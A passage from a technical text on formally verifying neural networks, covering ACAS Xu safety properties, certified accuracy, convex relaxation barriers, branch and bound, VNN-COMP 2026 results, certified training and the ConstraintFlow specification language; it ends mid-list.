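Global properties are hard to specify for vision networks because single pixels have no clear meaning. A controller's inputs are often physical quantities, so engineers can state requirements over whole regions of the input space.

Katz and colleagues verified networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system under development in the United States. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. There are 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict", weak and strong left turns, and weak and strong right turns. The network advises the action with the lowest score,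 so proving that it advises "strong right" means showing that every other score minus the "strong right" score is positive.

One of the ten properties, φ3, concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. Its input set is a box: a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, an intruder heading of at least 3.10 radians relative to the aircraft's own, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. It holds if at least one other advisory scores lower at each input, and that advisory may be a left turn for some inputs and a right turn for others. A certifier can prove the property with a single margin only if the same advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict" throughout the box. Otherwise it has to split the box or reason about several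 margins together.

Katz and colleagues proved φ3 on all 42 networks to which it applies. Their other results show that a property can fail because of a fault in the network or in the property itself. Property φ8 requires one network to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" in a certain region. The solver found an input where it advised neither, which confirmed a mismatch with the lookup table that simulations had also revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later attributed this to the property and judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

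Even a correct property of this kind covers only one decision. An aircraft receives new advice every second while both aircraft move, and whether they collide depends on the whole sequence. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed such sequences under the favourable assumptions that sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys each advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They rounded the state of the two aircraft to a grid so they could run the networks on every relevant grid cell. They then worked backwards from near-collisions to see whether any path to one began with the aircraft out of range of each other.

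The search found such paths within a minute, and replaying them with the original networks, without rounding, also led to near-collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it when the advisories turned it back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran proved safety when the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the rounded system.

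Proofs about a network can contribute to a proof about the aircraft that uses it. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports 177 input regions in which ACAS Xu networks provably never give wrong advice, or never give particular kinds of it. It proposes using these results as contracts, which are facts that a separate check of the whole system can assume. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) combines network verification with an analysis of the aircraft's motion, and reports safety proofs for two notional systems.

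### Properties that compare several runs

Some requirements cannot be checked by looking at one output at a time. A model of house prices should not give a lower price when a house gains a room and nothing else changes. This is monotonicity, and it relates two runs of the same network. A relational property consists of an input set for each run, a condition linking the inputs, and a condition on the outputs taken together. Other examples include:

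- robustness to a universal perturbation, where an attacker must add the same change to several images and succeeds only if the network misclassifies all of them
- agreement between a network and its compressed version on the same inputs
- global robustness, which compares the outputs for any two inputs that are close together.

A certifier can place two copies of the network side by side, treat them as one network and bound the difference between their outputs. Katz and colleagues encoded global robustness this way, but succeeded only on small networks. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and the input set is no longer a small neighbourhood.

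Bounding the copies separately ignores how they are related. Suppose we want to prove that y in the example network never falls when x1 rises to x1′ and x2 stays the same. DeepPoly puts both outputs in [0, 3], so separate bounds show only that y′ − y ≥ −3. If the certifier tracks differences instead, it finds that h1 and h2 both rise by x1′ − x1. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so neither r1 nor r2 can fall, and y′ − y ≥ 0.

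The DiffPoly domain applies this idea to larger networks. It keeps DeepPoly's bounds for each copy and adds bounds on the difference between two copies of the same neuron. The certifier RaVeN uses DiffPoly and passes the resulting constraints to a MILP solver.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually summarise robustness proofs by certified accuracy, the share of all test inputs for which the certifier proves that the network gives every point in the surrounding input set the correct label. This equals 100 per cent minus the verified error. An input that the network misclassifies counts as a failure, even if the network gives the same wrong label across the whole set.

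Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and the certifier proves robustness for 600 of those 950. Certified accuracy is then 60 per cent. Some papers divide by the number of correctly classified images instead, which gives about 63 per cent. The measure requires correct classification as well as robustness because a network that always outputs the same class is perfectly robust, but its certified accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set is only 10 per cent.

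Certified accuracy from a sound certifier is a lower bound on the share of test inputs on which the network is both correct and robust, because an "unknown" counts as a failure. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on that share, because a stronger attack might succeed where that one failed.

### What a proof covers

A proof covers every input in φ, including the worst one, even if nobody has found it. The proof is about the network as a function on real numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding or software faults. Bak and Tran's results on ACAS Xu show how much testing can miss. They ran 150 million random simulations of encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically, and found about seven near-collisions. The aircraft using the system flew at 343 feet per second or less in all of them, but their backward search had found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

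The proof guarantees nothing about inputs outside φ. A certificate for brightness changes of up to 0.1 per pixel does not cover a change of 0.11 or a rotation of a few degrees. Coverage also depends on the norm. An L∞ certificate of radius ε covers every change of Euclidean length up to ε, but a Euclidean certificate of radius r guarantees an L∞ radius of only r/√d for an input with d coordinates. For a 784-pixel image, that is r/28.

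A proof also does not establish that the predicted label is correct. Researchers know the correct class in testing, but in use the certifier can show only that the network's prediction stays the same around the input it received. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that an attacker may already have altered this input. If the network misclassifies the altered image, the certifier can correctly prove that the wrong class is stable around it. They therefore describe a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest change of class.

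The correct label can also change inside φ. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an MNIST network with 87 per cent certified accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.4. With pixels between 0 and 1, that radius is large enough for a black pixel to rise to 0.4 and a white one to fall to 0.6. They altered test digits within this limit to look like other digits, some with a program that borrowed strokes from similar training images and others by hand, and asked people to label the results. The network agreed with the people on 60 per cent of the program's images and 12 per cent of the handmade ones. The certificates were mathematically valid, but the network kept the old label for many images that now showed a different digit.

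A larger certified radius is not always better. At a radius of 0.5, a uniformly grey image lies in the input set of every digit, so no network can be robust around two digits with different labels. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends choosing radii carefully for this reason.

### The dispute over norm balls

Critics of robustness research argue that small norm balls have little to do with real attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) called most of the problems in the defence literature "toy games" with no specific security concern behind them. One of its examples is someone who wants to get an illegal stream of a boxing match past a copyright filter. The change to the video doesn't have to be small, because viewers will put up with a cropped picture, an added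 border or footage of a television screen. Other attackers need not start from a genuine input.

One reply is to certify a better set of inputs than a norm ball. Abstract interpretation allows this, and certifiers already handle rotations and scalings. This works for changes that can be described with a few parameters, but nobody has a formula for everything a video pirate might try. Tramèr and colleagues identified a deeper obstacle. A distance that always placed images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels would let anyone classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled example. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the original classification problem.

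Besides leaving out some attacks that are easy to carry out, a norm ball can be too demanding because it includes attacks that are hard to carry out. Singh, Laurel and colleagues cite research suggesting that attackers often cannot tailor a change to each input and have to find one that works on many. Ordinary local robustness is then too pessimistic, which is one reason to study universal perturbations.

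Defenders of certification can also argue that a partial guarantee is better than none. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but worry that people will take "certified" to mean "secure" and neglect other protections. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search for adversarial examples. Stating φ and the radius alongside every result would reduce the first danger, which comes from how people describe certificates. The second is a reason to restrict access to the certificates.

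The objection is weakest when the input set describes something physical. If a distance sensor is accurate to within 50 feet, the true distance lies within 50 feet of its reading, and a proof over that interval covers the sensor's error without assuming anything about an attacker.

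## Why do true properties go unproved, and how far do certifiers reach today?

The output y of the example network never exceeds 2, so the claim y ≤ 2.5 is true. But the basic domains give looser bounds, y ≤ 4 for intervals and y ≤ 3 for both DeepZ and DeepPoly, so all three certifiers return "unknown".

DeepPoly keeps only one lower line for each unstable ReLU, but the missing line is not to blame. Suppose a certifier keeps both lower lines as well as the upper one:

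r ≥ 0, r ≥ h, r ≤ h/2 + 1.

These constraints enclose a triangle in the (h, r) plane. The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over [−2, 2], the smallest convex set containing that graph, so no convex relaxation of r in terms of h alone can be tighter.

A linear programming solver can now maximise r1 + r2 under both sets of constraints and the affine equations for h1 and h2. It still returns 3, because both sets allow r1 = r2 = 1.5 at the input (1, 0).

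### Constraints that link several neurons

The two triangles leave out how h1 and h2 are related. Each ranges over [−2, 2], but they cannot both be near an end of that range at once. Since h1 + h2 = 2·x1 and h1 − h2 = 2·x2,

|h1| + |h2| = max(|h1 + h2|, |h1 − h2|) = max(2·|x1|, 2·|x2|) ≤ 2.

The pair (h1, h2) therefore lies in a diamond with half the area of the square that the two ranges allow. Because ReLU(h) = (h + |h|)/2, this gives

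r1 + r2 = (h1 + h2)/2 + (|h1| + |h2|)/2 ≤ (h1 + h2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

Adding the two separate upper lines gives (h1 + h2)/2 + 2. The joint constraint gives (h1 + h2)/2 + 1, which is enough to reach the true maximum.

Gagandeep Singh and others generalized this idea in 2019 in a method called k-ReLU, which Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, describe as the first multi-neuron relaxation. It takes up to k unstable ReLUs in one layer and a polytope that contains their joint inputs. The signs of the inputs cut this polytope into at most 2^k pieces. Every ReLU in the group is linear on each piece, so the certifier can compute the outputs piece by piece and take the convex hull of the results. The diamond has four pieces, and r1 + r2 ≤ (h1 + h2)/2 + 1 defines one face of the resulting hull.

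The gain depends on the polytope. If the certifier had only the two ranges and used the whole square, the joint hull would be no tighter than the two separate triangles, and the bound would stay at 3. The choice of groups also matters, because a layer with 100 unstable ReLUs contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The certifier kPoly applies k-ReLU to small groups. Its successor PRIMA computes approximate hulls, which take less time, so it can handle more groups and let them overlap.

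A certifier can also get below 3 while treating one ReLU at a time if it relates each output to the whole previous layer. In the example, r1 ≤ 1 + x2, because neither 0 nor x1 + x2 can exceed 1 + x2 when the inputs lie in the square. Similarly, r2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two bounds gives r1 + r2 ≤ 2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a relaxation of this kind and reports that a fast propagation algorithm using it beat the best possible result from triangles.

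### Better slopes

Choosing better lower lines also tightens the bounds. Every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, so α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the final bound.

This does nothing for the claim y ≤ 2.5, because the upper bound on y uses only the upper lines. It does help with z = y − 2·x1, which is never negative. With a common slope λ for both ReLUs,

z ≥ λ·h1 + λ·h2 − 2·x1 = −2(1 − λ)·x1 ≥ −2(1 − λ).

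Gradient ascent starts at λ = 1/2, where the bound is −1. The bound rises by 2 for each unit increase in λ, so the ascent moves λ to 1, where the bound is exactly 0. A real network has many slopes to adjust at once, but the user can stop the ascent at any time and still have a valid bound.

α-CROWN is one component of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). In their own description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, its developers explain that they optimise the bounds on hidden neurons and on the output together. Tighter hidden bounds help twice, since they make some ReLUs stable and bring the upper lines closer to the rest.

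### Branch and bound

When the bound is still too loose, a verifier can split the problem using branch and bound. It picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one with h ≥ 0, where r = h, and one with h ≤ 0, where r = 0. It then bounds each subproblem separately and splits again any whose bound doesn't prove the property.

To prove y ≤ 2.5, start by splitting on the sign of h1.

- If h1 ≤ 0, then r1 = 0 and y = r2 ≤ h2/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This subproblem closes.
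- If h1 ≥ 0, then y ≤ h1 + h2/2 + 1 = 3·x1/2 + x2/2 + 1, which can be as large as 3. This subproblem needs another split, on h2.
- If h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0, then y = h1 + h2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
- If h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≤ 0, then y = h1 ≤ 2.

The three closed subproblems cover the whole square, so together they prove y ≤ 2.5 and the tighter bound y ≤ 2. The first split alone gives an overall bound of 3.

In these subproblems, the certifier could ignore the condition on h1 once it had replaced the ReLU. That is not always good enough. Suppose the network also computes v = y + 2·x2. Where h1 ≤ 0, the same upper line for r2 gives

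v ≤ x1/2 + 3·x2/2 + 1.

On the square this reaches 3 at (1, 1), but h1 = 2 there, so the point does not belong to the subproblem. β-CROWN brings the split condition back into the bound. Since −h1 is never negative in this subproblem, adding β·(−h1) to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid for every β ≥ 0:

v ≤ x1/2 + 3·x2/2 + 1 − β(x1 + x2).

With β = 1, the right-hand side becomes −x1/2 + x2/2 + 1, which is at most 2. The network attains that value at (−1, 1), so the bound is exact. β-CROWN uses one such multiplier for each split neuron and adds its term when the backward pass reaches that neuron. It optimises both the multipliers and the slopes by gradient steps, so it can process many subproblems in parallel on a GPU without calling a linear programming solver for each.

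Branch and bound makes the method complete. Once every ReLU has a fixed sign, the network is affine on each subproblem, and linear programming gives the exact answer. However, n unstable ReLUs can produce 2^n subproblems. In practice the verifier settles most branches well before fixing every ReLU, but with a time limit it will still leave some properties undecided.

If a network has few inputs, the verifier can split the input set instead. Splitting the example square into four equal strips along x2 tightens the ranges of h1 and h2 in each strip, and DeepPoly's upper bounds on y become 2.4, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.4, which also proves y ≤ 2.5. This approach suits a controller with five inputs better than a 784-pixel image, because halving each pixel's range would produce 2^784 boxes. PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on large ones.

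### The convex relaxation barrier

For the example network, 3 is the best upper bound that triangles can give. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the same limit for networks in general in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Their framework covers methods that enclose each activation function between a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. The tightest such bounds are the greatest convex function below the activation and the smallest concave function above it, which for ReLU form the triangle. DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all belong to this family, so none of them can give a tighter bound than this optimal relaxation.

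Some verifiers work with the dual problem instead. They attach a multiplier to each of the network's equations, much as β-CROWN does for its split conditions, and every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues proved that the dual of the original, exact problem has the same optimum as the dual of the relaxed one for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, so these verifiers face the same barrier.

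The theorem does not establish how loose the optimal relaxation is on real networks. To measure this, "A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" solved the relaxed problem exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 years of processor time. It compared the results with those of an earlier, faster dual method and of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's gradient towards a misclassified input. PGD consistently needed perturbations 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the fast method could certify, and the optimal relaxation closed little of that gap.

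Part of the gap could be due to the attack, since PGD may miss smaller perturbations that also work. But when some of the results were compared with those of an exact MILP solver, the relaxation still accounted for a substantial part of it. Faster or cleverer ways of solving the triangle relaxation would therefore not be enough to close the gap. The barrier does not apply to multi-neuron constraints, to branch and bound, or to semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that needs more computation but can relate neurons through their products.

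### Limits of multi-neuron relaxations

Joint constraints are enough for the example, but Mao and colleagues proved that such constraints are not enough for every network. They considered the most precise relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which computes the exact convex hull of each layer's behaviour, however many neurons the layer has. This already requires too much computation for large networks.

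Their counterexample takes the same input square and computes

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5), u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5),

followed by the output |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which further ReLUs can compute. The pair (u1, u2) equals (2, 0) at one corner of the square and (0, 2) at another. A convex set containing both must contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. The network never reaches this midpoint. When both u1 and u2 are positive, their sum is −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1. The true minimum of the output is 1, but the relaxation cannot prove any lower bound above 0.

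Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error arbitrarily large. The general theorem is therefore that, for every polytope of inputs and every error T > 0, there is a ReLU network on which even this relaxation misses the true minimum by at least T. The same holds for the maximum.

A relaxation that relates several consecutive layers still has this problem unless it covers all of them. If it handles 90 per cent of a network's layers jointly, for example, one can separate the two halves of the counterexample by inserting enough layers that only copy their inputs. No jointly handled group then connects the halves directly. Mao and colleagues proved that this works for every fraction below 100 per cent, and named the result the universal convex barrier. Analogous results hold for sigmoid and tanh networks.

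They also proved a positive result. For any ReLU network and any polytope of inputs, there is another network that gives the same outputs on that polytope and for which the best layerwise relaxation is exact. The construction clips the output at its true minimum and maximum. In the example network, this means appending one ReLU:

y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y).

On the square, y′ equals y because y never exceeds 2. Every certifier that uses the fact that a ReLU's output cannot be negative now proves y′ ≤ 2, and intervals give exactly [0, 2]. However, building the clip requires knowing the bound in advance, so the construction is of theoretical interest only.

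Mao and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 theorem by Baader and others that no ReLU network computing max(x1, x2) gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation. The theorem must concern exactness on every box within the domain, because on the single box [0, 1] × [0, 1], clipping the output at 1 makes even interval bounds exact. The unclipped network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) computes the maximum, and its largest value on this box is 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while a relaxation that relates the ReLU's output to everything in the previous layer gives exactly 1.

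Rewriting a network can also make a property harder to prove. Relusplitter, a test-case generator by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, replaces stable neurons with unstable ones without changing the function the network computes. How tight a bound is therefore depends on both the function and how it is written as a network.

The most useful result for practical verifiers is Mao and colleagues' comparison of how many subproblems branch and bound needs to guarantee exact bounds. When each ReLU is relaxed separately, their procedure keeps splitting until every neuron is stable. With the best layerwise relaxation, it can stop as soon as each layer maps the subproblem to a convex set, so it never needs more subproblems and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. On the example network, the pairs (r1, r2) already fill a triangle, so the layerwise relaxation needs one subproblem, compared with four for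 separate ReLUs.

But each of those bounds takes much longer to compute, so a proof with fewer subproblems isn't necessarily faster. α,β-CROWN has cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that can involve several neurons. Mao and colleagues overlook these when they write that all existing branch-and-bound verifiers use single-neuron relaxations.

### Two theorems about intervals

Intervals are the crudest of the domains, but Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that they can be almost exact on suitable networks. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box in the region, interval analysis of the network gives bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. A single point is also a box, so the network approximates f itself to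 within δ. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result beyond ReLU to a broad class of activation functions.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network classifying just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

The two theorems are compatible because the specification is chosen before the network in the positive theorem and after it in the negative one. Suppose an engineer first fixes a specification, such as a small box around each of three points and the class that every input in the box should receive. Some continuous function f is at least 1 on the boxes of one class and at most −1 on those of the other. With δ = 0.5, the positive theorem guarantees a network whose interval bounds have the right sign on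 every box. The negative theorem implies that this network also satisfies another specification that intervals cannot prove. The engineer could build a new network for that specification, but the new network would also satisfy some specification that intervals cannot prove.

Mirman and colleagues also prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points, separated by distance 2, that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness at radius α. The number of points needed grows at most in proportion to 1/α. This does not contradict the positive theorem either, because that theorem allows as many layers as its construction needs.

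Neither theorem settles how useful intervals are in practice. The network that the positive theorem guarantees may be too large to run, and training may not find it. The negative theorem shows that intervals cannot prove some true specification, but that specification may be one that nobody needs.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the broadest comparison of current tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its regular track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Ladner and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 instances. They ran each tool on cloud hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong verdict lost 150,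 and they scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100.

α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and 3,108 solved instances. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and combined zonotopes, optimised slopes, MILP solving and branch and bound. PyRAT was third with 1,814 points.

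A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple gives some idea of how much branching adds. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, with no branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. The comparison overstates the effect of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of several benchmarks had removed properties that CROWN could already prove. On a malware classification benchmark whose description mentions no such filter, SuperSimple found 120 of the winner's 121 proofs.

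The results of α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks show how much difficulty varies:

| Benchmark | Parameters in largest network | Instances | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu controllers | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
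| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The ACAS Xu benchmark uses the networks and properties on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Some of those proofs originally took days, and some attempts never finished. Three tools now solve each of the 186 instances within the 116-second limit.

VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, with 150,528 input values. The result is impressive, but there are only 18 instances, and some let only a single pixel change, which leaves most of the network's neurons stable. The result does not show that a verifier could certify VGG16 against small changes to every pixel of most images.

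The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their instances unsolved. A transformer multiplies computed values and applies softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add to 1. Both operations are harder to enclose than ReLU. The benchmark's designers had already simplified the models, keeping only two or three layers and replacing the usual normalisation with one that is easier to verify. They allowed each pixel to change by just 1/255.

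A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This result needs independent confirmation because the designers had removed almost every instance with a known counterexample, so a false claim of proof would probably go undetected.

No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights or activations take only the values −1 and 1. Their sign function jumps from one value to the other, so a small uncertainty about its input can leave its output undetermined. However, counterexamples showed that 36 of these properties were false, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

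The organisers also added properties that relate several runs or several networks. Four tools disproved all 50 monotonicity properties in a new ACAS Xu benchmark. In another benchmark, which compares ACAS Xu networks, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and disproved the remaining four.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

A proof is easier to find if the network was trained for certification. Certified training includes the certifier's bound in the training loss, as Gowal and colleagues did with intervals.

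A small change to the example network shows how training on interval bounds can both help and harm. Let h2 = x1 − c·x2, where c is a trainable weight between 0 and 1. The interval upper bound on y is then 3 + c, and the true maximum is 3 − c. At c = 1 these are 4 and 2, as before. Training that lowers the interval bound reduces c, and at c = 0 both numbers equal 3. The bound is then exact, so intervals can prove y ≤ 3. But the true maximum has risen from 2 to 3, and r2 no longer depends on x2. Training on interval bounds discourages weights whose effects cancel, and an accurate network may need those weights.

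Recent methods therefore use intervals more sparingly. MTL-IBP, for example, trains on a weighted sum of two losses, one on perturbed images that an attack finds and the other on the interval worst case. A small weight on the interval loss constrains the network less. Intervals alone may then fail to certify the network, but the bounds are tight enough for a stronger verifier to finish many of the proofs.

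Konstantin Kaulen contributed six networks of this kind to the 2026 competition and describes them as state of the art. Ladner and colleagues report the following results for 10,000 test images per network. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image, and the last column gives the share of images on which it timed out. All radii use the L∞ norm.

| Data and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
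|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CNN-7 is a small network by current standards, with seven convolutional and linear layers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as widely adopted in this field. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images, so it is harder than CIFAR-10 but much easier than full-size ImageNet.

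Training a network to be certifiable greatly reduces its ordinary accuracy. Convolutional networks trained without this constraint routinely exceed 90 per cent on CIFAR-10. The standard CNN-7 reaches 83.54 per cent at a radius of 2/255 but only 57.19 per cent at 8/255, where it misclassifies more than four in ten unmodified images. Some of this loss comes from requiring robustness, which can conflict with accuracy whatever the verification method. The rest comes from requiring a network that the certifier can handle, and these figures do not separate the two effects.

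Progress at the larger radius has been slow. Gowal and colleagues' 2018 result amounts to a certified accuracy of 32.04 per cent, about 3.5 points below the best figure in the table. Lipschitz-based methods, which are of a different kind, do better at this radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the unquestioned state of the art for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They build or train the network so that its outputs cannot change faster than a known rate, and the certified radius follows directly from that rate.

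The timeouts limit what the table can show about robustness. At 2/255, the standard CNN-7 is correct and robust on between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent of the test images, depending on how many of the undecided images are robust. For the wide version, the range is 60.28 to 74.61 per cent. The wide network may therefore be more robust than the standard one, even though its certified accuracy is lower.

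Resolving these cases takes a lot of computation. The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks used almost 35 days of running time. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports using a cluster with four Nvidia H100 GPUs per node for its complete verification. The competition included 60 properties from the six networks, chosen to favour slow and unsolved ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, and SuperSimple, which does no branching, proved none.

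## How is a certifier written down one neuron at a time?

DeepPoly's rules fit on a page, but the programs that run them have thousands of lines. The rules consist of four bounds for each neuron, one formula for affine neurons, three cases for ReLU, and backsubstitution. In *ConstraintFlow*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the difficulty of writing these programs to data structures. Existing libraries store neurons as objects and polyhedral expressions as large arrays that rely on pointers, which makes the code hard to write and keep sound.

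The ConstraintFlow paper proposed a small programming language of the same name, in which a designer writes only the certifier's rules. Singh and colleagues' 2025 paper on automated soundness proofs gave the language a complete grammar, a type system and an exact definition of what each program computes.

A ConstraintFlow program is a neuron-level specification. It defines what the certifier does to one representative neuron, and the same rules apply to every neuron. The program declares an abstract shape, gives a transformer for each operation, and ends with a Flow statement that sets the order of computation. It takes the network's graph and weights as inputs, so it isn't specific to one network.

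### The abstract shape

Certifiers are written mainly with four types. A `Real` is a number and a `Neuron` is a neuron of the network. A `PolyExp` is a polyhedral expression, such as h1/2 + 1. A `SymExp` is an affine combination of noise variables, such as 1 + ε1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2. The keyword `sym` creates a new noise variable with range [−1, 1].

The DeepPoly specification opens by naming the four fields of its shape:

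```
Def shape as (Real l, Real u, PolyExp L, PolyExp U)
```

The designer then states in braces what the fields mean. The placeholder `curr` stands for the current neuron, and `curr[l]` is its field l, so `curr[l] <= curr` means that l is a lower bound on the neuron's value. Three similar conditions cover u, L and U. Together, the four conditions form DeepPoly's soundness constraint, l ≤ n ≤ u and L ≤ n ≤ U, where n is the neuron's value.

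An interval certifier needs only l and u, while a zonotope certifier needs a field Z of type `SymExp`. Z is a noise expression that takes many values, so an inequality cannot express what it means. ConstraintFlow therefore has the operator `<>`. The constraint `curr <> curr[Z]` means that some choice of values in [−1, 1] for the noise variables makes Z equal to the neuron's value.

### A transformer for each operation

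A transformer returns one expression for each field of the shape, in the order the fields are declared. It can read `curr` and a second placeholder, `prev`, which stands for the inputs of the current neuron. `prev` is a list for an affine neuron and a single neuron for a ReLU. The weights and the bias are available as `curr[w]` and `curr[b]`.

In DeepPoly's affine transformer, the fields L and U are both

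```
prev.dot(curr[w]) + curr[b]
```

The construct `dot` multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, so this is the neuron's formula. For the output y of the example network, `prev` is the list r1, r2, both weights are 1 and the bias is 0, which gives r1 + r2. The result is a `PolyExp`. The language handles arithmetic on these expressions, so when a program adds two of them, it adds each neuron's coefficients without any code from the designer.

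The fields l and u come from the same expression through two functions, `backsubs_lower` and `backsubs_upper`, which carry out backsubstitution.

The ReLU transformer chooses among three cases with the conditional operator `test ? a : b`, which returns a if the test is true and b otherwise:

| Test | l | u | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `prev[l] > 0` | `prev[l]` | `prev[u]` | `prev` | `prev` |
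| `prev[u] < 0` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | `prev[u]` | 0 | the upper line |

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, so for r1 the transformer returns U = h1/2 + 1.

### Backsubstitution with map and traverse

The construct `map` applies a function to every neuron in a polyhedral expression, together with its coefficient, and adds the results. If e = c0 + c1·n1 + … + ck·nk, then

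e.map(f) = c0 + f(n1, c1) + … + f(nk, ck).

DeepPoly uses `map` with four short functions. Two of them serve the upper bound:

| Function | Result if c ≥ 0 | Result if c < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| `concretize_upper(n, c)` | c · `n[u]` | c · `n[l]` |
| `replace_upper(n, c)` | c · `n[U]` | c · `n[L]` |

The other two, `concretize_lower` and `replace_lower`, swap the two columns of results.

Applying `concretize_upper` to r1 + r2 gives 2 + 2 = 4, the interval bound. Applying `replace_upper` instead performs one round of backsubstitution and gives h1/2 + h2/2 + 2. A designer who knew the network's depth could write `map(replace_upper)` the right number of times, but the specification has to work for networks of any depth.

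The construct `traverse` repeats the replacement for as long as necessary. It takes a direction, a priority function, a stopping function and a replacement function. It keeps a set of active neurons, which are those in the current expression that do not meet the stopping condition. In each round it

1. picks the active neurons with the highest priority,
2. applies the replacement function to their terms and leaves the other terms unchanged,
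3. adds everything up, and
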